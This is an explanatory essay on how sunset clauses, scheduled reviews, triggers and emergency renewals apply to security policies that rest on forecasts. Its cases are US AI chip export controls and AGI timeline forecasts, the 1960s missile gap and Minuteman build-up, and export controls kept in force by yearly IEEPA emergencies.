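# Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and triggers for security policies that rest on AI forecasts

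## Policies that rest on a forecast, and the ways to revise them

Governments sometimes restrict a technology, or spend public money on it, because they expect something to happen by a certain date. A *forecast-dependent policy* is one whose main justification fails if a stated forecast of this kind turns out wrong. The clearest current case is US export controls on AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, these controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters often defend the restrictions by arguing that very powerful AI is only a few years away, and they give the same reason for public support of data centers and chip factories. Because forecasts can fail or come true early, legislators have devices for revising policies, such as expiry dates, compulsory reviews and adjustable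 thresholds. Embargoes, surveillance laws and chip policies differ in whether they include these devices.

### The argument for chip controls

The argument has three premises:

1. Controls buy a limited delay, during which China has much less computing power for AI than the United States.
2. Very powerful AI will arrive within that delay.
3. A lead at that moment matters greatly.

All three appear in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to arrive by 2028 and estimates that US models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones today. It thinks tighter controls and measures against *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a better one) might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if policymakers act soon. The lead matters so much because it compounds. More computing power allows more experiments,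 which yield better algorithms, and AI systems do a growing share of the research themselves.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an earlier date. He thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that both the United States and China would have such systems if China could get millions of chips by then, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. He said only that this temporary lead might become a durable one.

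Every premise here is a forecast, but the timing of the whole policy depends on the forecast of when very powerful AI will arrive. Let *B* be the date when a control begins to reduce the AI that China can build, *T* the date when very powerful AI arrives, and *C* the date when Chinese firms can make enough good chips of their own. The argument works only if *B* < *T* < *C*. If *T* falls before *B*, the control takes effect too late. If *T* falls after *C*, the United States will have given up chip sales and spurred a Chinese chip industry, and will have no lead in chips when very powerful AI arrives.

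*B* and *C* are also forecasts, though more ordinary ones, about delivery times and factories. The analysis in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early 2025 brief by the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), depends on *T* and *C*. Supporters of chip controls expect transformative AI within two or three years. Skeptics think it may take ten or more, and they expect China to make its own chips by then. ICLE quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thinks the restrictions will make China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term".

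The premise about the value of a lead contains no date, so it doesn't indicate when the controls should end. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies like semiconductors was no longer enough. The new aim was "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase that The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) uses as a heading. No official can ever report having achieved that aim. Anthropic describes a window that may soon close, which suggests controls with an end date, but it also denies that the competition has a finish line, which suggests permanent ones.

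### How soon a control takes effect

Some writers on AI policy argue that if very powerful AI arrives before 2028, it is too late for chip policy to matter, because companies and governments have already decided where the chips will be. Chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed about five years to produce chips there. They also argue that if AI develops slowly, adding a few percentage points to yearly growth, it will spread everywhere before any country gains a decisive advantage. Wealth would then go to whoever uses AI best, and chip ownership would matter little.

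The reply is that this combines two kinds of control with very different delays. A ban on selling finished chips works fast. A Chinese company would have needed 6 to 12 months to buy and install the chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them, so the ban affects AI systems after one to two and a half years, or sooner if the company only wanted the chips to run existing models. Controls on chipmaking equipment work more slowly because they have to hold back factories first. China lost access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest chip features, in 2019, and on this account the effect on its leading chipmaker, SMIC, was plain by 2023. The effect takes another year or two to pass from chips to models. A decision made in 2025 would therefore affect Chinese AI in about 2027 if it banned chip sales and in about 2030 if it restricted equipment.

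Skeptics accept these figures but reply that people who expect very powerful AI in 2029 or 2030 gain almost nothing from an equipment control that starts to matter in 2030. This seems right for new equipment controls, but it does not apply to chip controls or to equipment controls that are already several years old. Because chip controls suit a short forecast and equipment controls suit a long one, a government that changes its forecast may want to change which of the two it relies on. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom ICLE cites among those skeptical of chip controls, already favors the policy that suits a long forecast. He would tighten the controls on equipment and drop those on finished chips.

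With the same delays, a chip control adopted at the end of 2026 would begin to affect Chinese models between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, and an equipment control in about 2031. But the delay also depends on how big training runs become. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that in the near term China can combine smuggled, modified and domestic chips into a cluster as large as the biggest American ones, which then had about 100,000 chips. This stops working once a single leading model needs millions of chips, which the paper expects by 2030 if current trends continue. On this view, a longer timeline helps the controls, at least until Chinese factories catch up. Patel and Thompson conclude the opposite, and they differ from CSIS mostly over when Chinese factories will catch up.

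### How far apart the forecasts are

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) within two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that earlier in the year he had said three to five years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a severe test for AGI, which is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

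Shane Legg, a co-founder of the same laboratory, splits AGI into two milestones. *Minimal AGI* can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI can also do things like invent scientific theories. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent and said full AGI would follow three to six years later. Full AGI is closer to what Hassabis describes, and on Legg's timeline it would come in the early 2030s, a few years after Hassabis expects it, although the two forecasts sound similar.

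A panel of outside experts gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree in 2050 that such a system exists, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median for *superforecasters*, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

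These years all assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the dates move later. Someone who held exactly these views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2039 at 20 percent (0.8 × 0.25). That chance would reach 50 percent only when the conditional probability hit 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

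Definitions certainly explain some of the gap, since "every occupation" and a limit on cost are demanding requirements. But a system with the full range of human cognition would probably meet most of the panel's definition within a few years, so the wording can hardly account for two decades. Both sides also have known weaknesses. Company heads have an interest in short timelines, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by ICLE, adds a few years to their dates for that reason. The panel seems to have expected slow near-term progress. Its experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

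Other forecasters track other events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the group behind the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, covers, among other things, the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's timelines had become slightly shorter. A policymaker who asks when "powerful AI" will come can thus get an answer in the 2020s or in the second half of the century, depending partly on the forecaster and partly on the event.

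### What an export license is

Chip controls are a type of export control, which Cremean (2026) describes as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods across borders. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS keeps a control list, in which each entry has a number and a technical description; advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. The exporter checks an item's entry against the destination to see whether a *license requirement* applies, so being on the list does not in itself forbid a sale. BIS sorts countries into groups for this check, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.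 A license requirement can also apply to a particular buyer or use. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, treat these end-user and end-use controls as separate tools, and report that two rules of December 2024 added 140 companies to the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign buyers. If a license is required, the exporter applies to BIS, and officials decide the application under a *license review policy*: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case judgment.

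A government can therefore loosen a control by rewriting the technical description, by removing countries or buyers from the requirement, or by telling officials to approve what they used to refuse. A change in review policy can open or close a whole market without changing the control list.

### Five ways to revise a policy

The five tools below differ most in their *default*, meaning what happens to a policy when nobody decides anything.

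| Tool | Definition | Who must act, and on what evidence | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless someone acts to renew it | Supporters must win a renewal, usually in the legislature, with whatever evidence persuades a majority | The policy ends |
| Scheduled review | A duty to reassess a policy at set intervals | An agency must answer the questions that the law sets; someone with power to amend the policy must then act on the answers | The policy continues |
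| Trigger | A condition fixed in advance whose occurrence starts, tightens, loosens or ends a measure | Nobody, if the trigger is automatic; otherwise an official must certify, from a measurement chosen in advance, that the condition has occurred | The policy stays the same until the condition occurs; an automatic trigger then changes it |
| Delegated power to adjust | Authority for a president or agency to change a measure within limits that the legislature sets | The president or agency, on its own reading of the evidence | The policy continues at its last setting |
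| Temporary suspension | A power to stop applying a measure for a fixed period without repealing it | An official, usually after a formal finding, and again for each extension | The measure returns when the period ends |

Suppose a government adopts a chip control at the start of 2027 because it expects very powerful AI by the end of 2029, and the AI has not arrived by then. If a sunset clause ends the control on that date, supporters have to return to the legislature and explain why their new forecast deserves more trust than the old one. A scheduled review would record the failed forecast, but the control would continue until someone repealed it. An agency with delegated power could relax the control within weeks, or leave it in place without explaining why. A suspension would lift the control temporarily, but opponents of the control would have to win the decision again at every extension,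 whereas under a sunset clause that burden falls on supporters. Triggers are hard to apply to a late forecast because they normally respond to events, and the failure of AI to arrive is not an event. The drafter has to turn it into one, for example by writing that the control loosens if no system has passed a named test by a named date.

If the AI arrived in the middle of 2027, the sunset clause would not help, because its date is years off, and a review due in 2028 would come too late. An agency with delegated power can act quickly. BIS's latest chip rule, in November 2026, took effect three days after the agency filed it for public inspection. A *capability trigger*, tied to what AI systems can do or to a stand-in such as the computing power used in training, might work faster still, but somebody has to choose the capability beforehand. A trigger defined only as "AGI" could fire by 2028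 under Legg's minimal definition or in 2050 under the panel's.

ICLE recommends clear metrics for the forecasts behind export controls, and regular reassessment. This advice is sensible, but it amounts to a scheduled review, which on its own leaves the controls in place whatever the metrics show.

### The ratchet effect and lock-in

One thing that can defeat sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and triggers is the *ratchet effect*, the tendency of powers or restrictions to grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards. US technology controls have shown at least the growth. The Biden administration's slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds that the controls have expanded to cover chips, chipmaking equipment, AI, biotechnology and green technology. It would be a full ratchet if relations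 with China improved and the US lifted only some controls, such as those on green technology.

*Lock-in* is a state in which decision-makers have more to lose by reversing a policy than by keeping it, whatever its merits. (When Anthropic writes of "locking in" a lead, it means securing one.) ICLE gives an example of how this might happen. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips from Taiwan have a reason to develop their own, and once they succeed, it may be impossible to restore China's dependence on Taiwanese factories. A president who then lifted the export controls would be blamed for helping a rival, without regaining that dependence or many of the lost customers. Keeping the controls would be politically safer, even if the forecast behind them had proved wrong years earlier.

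A policy can be locked in without having expanded, and a ratchet can occur even where reversal would be easy, because nobody gets round to it. A sunset clause that forces a vote may be enough where a restriction survives mainly because nobody has to look at it again. The clause does much less against lock-in, because the legislators who vote on renewal face the same obstacles to reversal that kept the policy in place.

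## The missile gap: an arms build-up that outlasted its forecast

In the late 1950s, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. Politicians called the expected shortfall the *missile gap*. It never appeared, and by the end of September 1961 the US government had good evidence that it would not. The government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based missile of the period, although the outgoing Eisenhower administration had set a goal of 540.

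The program had no provision for ending if the forecast proved wrong. But each year's purchases had to go through the defense budget, which in effect gave officials a scheduled review, and several of them used it to say that the planned force was too large.

### The forecasts

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That autumn the Soviets launched the first two Sputnik satellites. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the missile gap controversy to the special intelligence estimate that followed, which judged that the Soviet missile tests had "an extremely high priority".

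Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staff member, collects the early numbers in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In late 1957 the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence projected 500. By early 1960 the CIA expected only 36 by the end of that year and had moved its date for reaching 100 back to mid-1961. The formal interagency estimate of February 1960 was higher, at 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

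Until January 1960 the estimates gave the number of missiles that the Soviet Union *could* deploy, and part of the error came from critics comparing this with the number that the United States planned to deploy. Some of the people who supplied or repeated the figures also benefited from high ones. The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, consistently gave the highest projections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories "were turning out missiles like sausages".

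The forecasts soon became an argument for spending. When a secret study of US defenses leaked in late 1957, one headline read "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". John F. Kennedy, campaigning for president in October 1960, said the Soviet Union would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war".

In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked for about $2 billion in additional military spending. He moved up the schedule for five submarines for Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, by ten months and proposed doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a newspaper had reported about two weeks earlier that the predicted missile gap was unlikely to materialize, apparently on the basis of a briefing by McNamara himself.

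### The correction

Firm numbers took longer, because the agencies had very little direct evidence. The CIA history describes "an information gap of major proportions" that photographs, intercepted communications and human sources closed only in late 1961. Gresham gives much of the credit to Corona, the first American photographic satellites. Analysts had learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test range, so they knew what to look for. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBM sites were most likely, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty.

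The standing estimate for mid-1961 was 50 to 100 operational Soviet launchers. A CIA memorandum of September 6, which the State Department later published, called this "probably too high" and reported that the intelligence agencies' own figures ranged from "a few" to 125. Later that month a new National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgment, cut the number to between 10 and 25. The text, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), records a dissent from the Air Force, which still put the number at about 50. Even the new estimate was too high; Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, puts the real number at four.

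In the estimate, the agencies attributed the low count to a Soviet decision, in about 1958, to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first-generation missiles and wait for a better model. But they thought the Soviet leaders still wanted several hundred missiles and would probably have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. Anyone who had believed in the gap could therefore conclude that it was only delayed. People who believe a forecast of very powerful AI could conclude the same if the predicted date passed without it.

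Even so, the gap had disappeared on every figure in the document. The United States planned to have 363 ICBMs and 144 Polaris missiles by mid-1963. The Air Force, in its dissent, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 250 by then.

### The Minuteman numbers

McNamara's plan for the next five years reached the White House within days of the new estimate. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, wrote that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers, so he seems not to have absorbed the lower count. He proposed 900 Minutemen in underground silos and 100 on railway cars by mid-1967. Planned and actual numbers then moved as follows:

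| Date of plan | Minutemen | Target date | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | 540 | mid-1964 | Eisenhower administration |
| September 1961 | 1,000 | mid-1967 | McNamara |
| September 1961 | 2,600 | mid-1967 | Air Force |
| Before November 1963 | 1,300 | mid-1969 | McNamara's earlier projection |
| November 1963 | 1,200 | mid-1969 | McNamara |
| November 1964 | 1,000 | not stated | McNamara |
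| Actual force | 1,000 | reached by 1967 | |

Comparing 540 with 1,000 is slightly unfair to Kennedy's officials, because the two figures have different dates. Eisenhower's goal of 540 was for mid-1964, and McNamara planned 600 for the same date, so the new administration hardly changed the early pace of the program. With evidence against the gap already available, it decided to continue the build-up after that date.

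### Why the build-up continued

By November 1961 the government had 600 Minutemen on order, which alone exceeded the Eisenhower goal. With those already ordered, the correction could realistically affect only missiles beyond the first 600. Money already committed to AI data centers may narrow later choices in the same way.

Contracts don't explain the next 400, though, and White House advisers could see this at the time. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most reviewers thought the proposed forces exceeded what "purely military grounds" could justify, especially given the newer intelligence. They asked whether the 29 Polaris submarines already committed might be enough, instead of 41. The Budget Bureau and Carl Kaysen, a deputy national security adviser, argued unsuccessfully for cuts to the missile program.

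One explanation for the final number is bargaining. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press), the standard history of the decision, treats the number as more a political settlement than a product of strategic analysis. The declassified papers fit this account quite well. They show that McNamara had to defend his figure against an Air Force that wanted 2,600, and that White House reviewers warned of a widespread public belief that security required ever more missiles.

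Two years later the budget director, Kermit Gordon, proposed a modest slowdown to President Johnson. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, he listed the arguments he expected against it. One was uncertainty about Soviet forces. The other two, which did not concern what the missiles were for, were that McNamara's number was already well below the Air Force's and the other service chiefs had agreed to it, and that Congress and the public might not accept a budget with no further strategic build-up.

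In November 1964, McNamara wanted to cut the approved Minuteman force from 1,200 to 1,000. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, Earle Wheeler openly offered a trade. He agreed to retire the older Atlas and Titan I missiles if the 200 Minutemen stayed, and suggested that the $515 million saved could help pay for them.

The other explanation is that new reasons replaced the old one. In September 1961 McNamara argued for *counterforce*, the ability to answer a Soviet attack by striking bomber bases and missile sites while holding back enough weapons to destroy cities. He did not argue that the United States was behind. Counterforce needed a long list of targets, and the biggest item on it, between 400 and 1,100 Soviet missiles in hardened silos by 1967, was itself a forecast. McNamara admitted that there was no evidence yet that the Soviet Union was hardening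 its missiles.

By his own calculations, the recommended force was also bad at this job. In the middle case for 1967, it would destroy 7 percent of the hardened missile sites. The larger forces that the services wanted, which would cost about $10 billion more over five years, would destroy 25 percent. Either would destroy 79 percent of industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities.

McNamara moved away from counterforce during 1962. By late 1963 the main test was *assured destruction*, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Gordon pointed out that under the conditions expected in 1969, the United States would pass this test using only its other weapons, without any Minutemen. The State Department's *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963) had already argued that a smaller Minuteman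 force would be enough.

Smith, a White House aide, gave further reasons for the build-up in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, a note to the national security adviser. He recommended buying more missiles than McNamara had asked for in the next budget because he thought continued pressure would make the Soviet Union more willing to agree to arms control. He also warned that an election year was a bad time to explain new military thinking to the public.

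In mid-1964 the Air Force derived its minimum of 1,200 missiles from a formula in *Air Force Proposed Changes to the Tentative Force Guidance*, a paper since published by the National Security Archive. The Air Force counted about 600 urgent targets and multiplied them by 1.67 to allow for missiles that would fail, which gave 1,000. It then added more for unknown targets and contingencies. With the 900 targets projected for 1970, the same formula gave about 1,500. The size of the American force was again being based on a forecast of Soviet missiles, three years after the first such forecast had proved wrong.

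From 1961 to 1964 the purpose of the force changed repeatedly, while its planned size stayed between 1,000 and 1,300 missiles. If reviewers ask each year whether a policy is still useful, they will probably hear that it is, because its supporters can bring a new reason each time. Checking first whether the original forecast had come true would at least have shown that the reason was new.

### The case for the build-up

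The best defense of the program is that much of it never depended on the gap. In his February 1961 budget review, published by the State Department, McNamara said that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, and only very indirectly on comparing numbers of missiles. American bombers sat on about 60 unprotected bases. Roughly a third of the bombers could take off within 15 minutes, and the rest were normally defenseless against a surprise attack. A small Soviet force could exploit that weakness almost as well as a large one, so missiles in submarines and hardened silos were a sensible remedy however many launchers the Soviets had.

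This justifies Polaris and several hundred Minutemen, but not easily the last few hundred. Gordon's memorandum gives the Pentagon's results for 1969 under pessimistic assumptions:

| Minutemen | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 29% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 32% | 53% |

A cautious planner could justify about 950 missiles, since that force almost exactly met the stated goal. The next 250 added three percentage points to each measure.

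The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected to the entire lesson that critics drew from the missile gap. He argued that the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than it had overestimated them, and that U.S. strategic budgets fell steeply after 1961. The second point matches McNamara's plan, in which yearly spending on strategic forces dropped from $9.3 billion in fiscal 1962 to $4.1 billion in fiscal 1967. But an arsenal can grow while budgets fall because, as the White House reviewers noted, the government buys a missile once and keeps it for years.

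Wohlstetter's first point is harder to dismiss. If forecasts err in both directions, a government needs some protection against a low one. But McNamara had a cheaper form of protection. He was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, and a missile took about 26 months to go from order to deployment. He was confident that intelligence would reveal a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. This is a good argument for keeping the factories ready and ordering fewer missiles.

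The corrected intelligence may also have restrained the final number of missiles. The force ended at well under half of what the Air Force had requested in 1961, and the plan fell from 1,300 to 1,000, the kind of partial retreat expected under the ratchet effect. Lower estimates of Soviet strength surely made it easier for McNamara to refuse the Air Force. But his main written argument was that extra missiles would destroy few extra targets, which would also have been true against a somewhat larger Soviet force. The papers therefore do not show how much of the restraint came from the new intelligence.

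The railway-based Minuteman never entered service. McNamara had requested it as insurance against particular dangers, such as a much larger Soviet ICBM force, and had written that he would recommend cancelling it if they did not arise. Within two months, the White House reviewers were calling its merits questionable. Writing the exit condition in advance probably helped, but the program was also easy to cancel because it was expensive and nobody had built the missiles yet.

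The limit on silo-based missiles lasted, but it did not limit the number of warheads. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara kept the force at 1,000 missiles for fiscal 1968 to 1972 and planned to equip 400 of them with several warheads each, which could strike separate targets.

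## US export controls kept alive by yearly emergencies after their statute expired

Unlike the Minuteman program, US export controls on goods with civilian and military uses had an end date. From 1979 they rested on the Export Administration Act, which expired several times, for the last time in August 2001. When the act lapsed, the president declared a national emergency over the lapse itself and used emergency powers to keep the old regulations in force, so exporters still needed licenses. Congress passed a replacement, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), in 2018, but presidents have continued to renew the 2001 emergency every year.

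### Why the act had an expiry date

Like its predecessor, the 1979 act had an end date. Presidents had to bridge lapses in the earlier law in 1972, 1974 and 1976. Congress probably wanted regular chances to revise a compromise that rarely satisfied anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* attributes decades of controversy to the difficulty of balancing national security against the competitiveness of American exporters. Because the law had an end date, companies that found the controls too strict and officials who found them too loose could both expect another chance to change them within a few years.

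An expiry date puts pressure on legislators only if something changes when it passes, and by 1979 they had seen that very little changed when the export control statute lapsed. Presidents Nixon and Ford had continued the controls under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law. In 1933 Congress had extended that law to any national emergency a president declared, with no time limit, and presidents came to use old emergencies for new purposes. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) describes how Lyndon Johnson limited foreign investment by US companies in 1968 under an emergency Harry Truman had declared in 1950 to impose sanctions on North Korea and China. When the export statute lapsed in 1976, Ford relied on an emergency Nixon had declared in 1971 over the US balance of payments.

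A Senate committee reported in 1974 that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since March 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA), which limited each new emergency to a year unless the president renewed it. It followed in 1977 with IEEPA, which gave presidents a narrower set of economic powers for peacetime emergencies. The House committee behind IEEPA wrote that emergencies "are by their nature rare and brief". Congress also limited the 1917 act to wartime, except for existing uses such as the Cuba embargo, which presidents must renew.

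### How an expired law became an emergency

From 1983, presidents used IEEPA to do what Nixon and Ford had done under the older law. The procedure has five steps:

1. The export statute expires, and the regulations lose their legal basis.
2. The president declares a national emergency under IEEPA. This requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.
3. The president orders the old regulations to continue under IEEPA, which allows a president to regulate or prohibit exports of any property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.
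4. The president reports the reasons to Congress at once, and then reports on the use of the powers at least every six months.
5. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it. A presidential message of March 2026, reprinted by congress.wiki (2026), sets out the rule: within the 90 days before the anniversary, the president must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and send it to Congress.

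The order of August 2001 described the threat as "related to the expiration of the Export Administration Act", so the immediate cause of the emergency was, strangely, that Congress had not passed a bill. The best defense of the order is that the danger lay in what foreign buyers could obtain once the controls stopped, which makes its source at least partly foreign.

Presidents have declared six of these emergencies. The dates come from *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a list kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

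| Emergency declared | Emergency ended | Length |
|---|---|---|
| October 14, 1983 | December 20, 1983 | about 2 months |
| March 30, 1984 | July 12, 1985 | about 15 months |
| September 30, 1990 | September 30, 1993 | 3 years |
| June 30, 1994 | August 19, 1994 | about 7 weeks |
| August 19, 1994 | April 4, 2001 | about 6 years and 8 months |
| August 17, 2001 | still in force | more than 25 years |

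The act was back in force in the gaps between emergencies, which ranged from about three months in early 1984 to more than five years from 1985 to 1990. The table dates the act's lapses only roughly, because an emergency could continue for some months after a lapse ended. An export control emergency was in force for about 28 of the nearly 35 years between October 1983 and the passage of ECRA in August 2018.

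### Renewal by signature

The yearly limit in the NEA is a sunset clause, but the president both holds the power and decides whether to renew it. Renewing the Export Administration Act took a majority in both houses, whereas a president only has to sign a short notice to renew the emergency. Four presidents have now renewed the 2001 emergency a total of 25 times. In *Notice—Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, Trump's (2018) full explanation for extending it another year was "Because the Congress has not renewed the Export Administration Act".

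Renewal is so routine that mistakes have had little effect. According to the Brennan Center, one of the emergencies concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House had issued the previous year's extension early and the next one late. Another, declared in 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended.

Presidents occasionally let an emergency expire. One that protected Russian property connected with uranium from nuclear weapons expired in June 2013, but a new emergency declared a year earlier already covered the same property. A clearer case came in July 2026, when the United States decided not to renew an emergency declared in 2020 over Hong Kong. Xinhua's *China welcomes U.S. decision not to extend Hong Kong-related national emergency* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which called the decision a step in carrying out what the two countries had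 agreed in trade talks. If that account is right, the anniversary gave the president a convenient moment to make a concession but did not lead to a finding that the original threat had passed.

The same mechanism applies to at least one current technology policy. In August 2026 the president renewed a 2023 emergency over American investment that helps "countries of concern" develop sensitive technologies. The president's stated reason was that these countries still exploit, or can exploit, such investment (Federal Register, 2026). A president could say that about almost any rival in almost any year, and the emergency can continue even if no forecast comes true.

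### What Congress was supposed to do

The NEA also scheduled regular reviews by Congress. Every six months, each house is to meet and "consider a vote" on whether an emergency should end. For the 2001 emergency, that would have meant 50 reviews by August 2026.

Casey and colleagues report that Congress never voted to end a national emergency between 1976 and 2019. From then until January 2024, members introduced 15 resolutions to end emergencies, five of them concerning IEEPA, but no emergency had ended without the president's agreement.

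The duty is weak because Congress only has to consider voting. It also became impractical as emergencies accumulated. The 2025 update of Casey, Rennack and Elsea's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* reports that presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA by September 2025, and 46 were still in force. Reviewing each of those 46 twice a year would mean 92 reviews a year in each house. Both totals had risen since January 2024, when 69 emergencies had been declared and 39 were in force.

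These emergencies last nearly nine years on average. That figure, from the 2024 edition, probably understates the true length, because more than half of the emergencies were still in force at the time of the count. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranians were holding US embassy staff hostage. The president renewed it for another year on November 3, 2026. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) explains that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981.

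A court decision also made it much harder for Congress to end an emergency. Under the original NEA, the two houses could do so by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. In 1983, the year of the first export control emergency under IEEPA, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive actions this way. Congress amended the NEA in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents of an emergency normally need two-thirds of both houses.

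Casey and colleagues discuss a reform that would require Congress to approve emergencies by joint resolution. An emergency would then end unless majorities in both houses supported it, whereas now it continues unless Congress can overcome a veto.

### What the lapse changed

The change of legal basis made little difference to exporters applying for licenses, since the regulations stayed the same. It mattered more to people who broke the rules or wanted to challenge them.

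While the act was expired, violators faced IEEPA's penalties, which did not cover attempted violations until September 1996 or conspiracy until 2007. On October 6, 1992, one new law raised the penalties and another lowered them. Since 2007, the criminal maximum has been a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The law as amended that year set the civil maximum at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction.

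ECRA's penalties were almost identical. The criminal maximum is the same, and the civil maximum is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. The government can also revoke violators' licenses and ban them from exporting. So for about the last decade of the lapse, weak penalties were no longer much of a reason to pass a new statute.

All five of Congress's changes to IEEPA's penalties came while export controls depended on that law. Legislators may not have had export controls in mind, since presidents mainly use IEEPA for sanctions. But they improved the law that was standing in for the expired export control statute without fixing the statute itself.

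Courts accepted most of the arrangement. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), a federal appeals court let the department keep export license applications secret under the expired act's confidentiality rule. The act had also let exporters appeal certain penalties directly to that court, but in *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), the court held that a president could not preserve this right by executive order. Exporters therefore lost the right while the restrictions on them stayed in force.

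IEEPA also exempts *informational materials*, such as publications, films and news feeds, from restrictions imposed under it, unless other law controls them for certain security reasons. This gave defendants a new argument, but it had little success. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona refused to apply the exemption to software subject to export controls.

### ECRA and the emergency that remained

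ECRA became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the yearly defense bill, 17 years after the last emergency began. Trump had renewed that emergency five days earlier. On the day he signed the new statute, the Federal Register printed his complaint that Congress had not acted.

ECRA repealed the Export Administration Act and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, has no expiry date. Legislators may have seen little point in setting one after 17 years in which the old law's expiry had only moved the decision to the White House. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule issued in November, calls ECRA the legal basis for the agency's main powers. AI chip controls therefore do not depend on a yearly emergency, but Congress also has no deadline for voting on whether to keep them.

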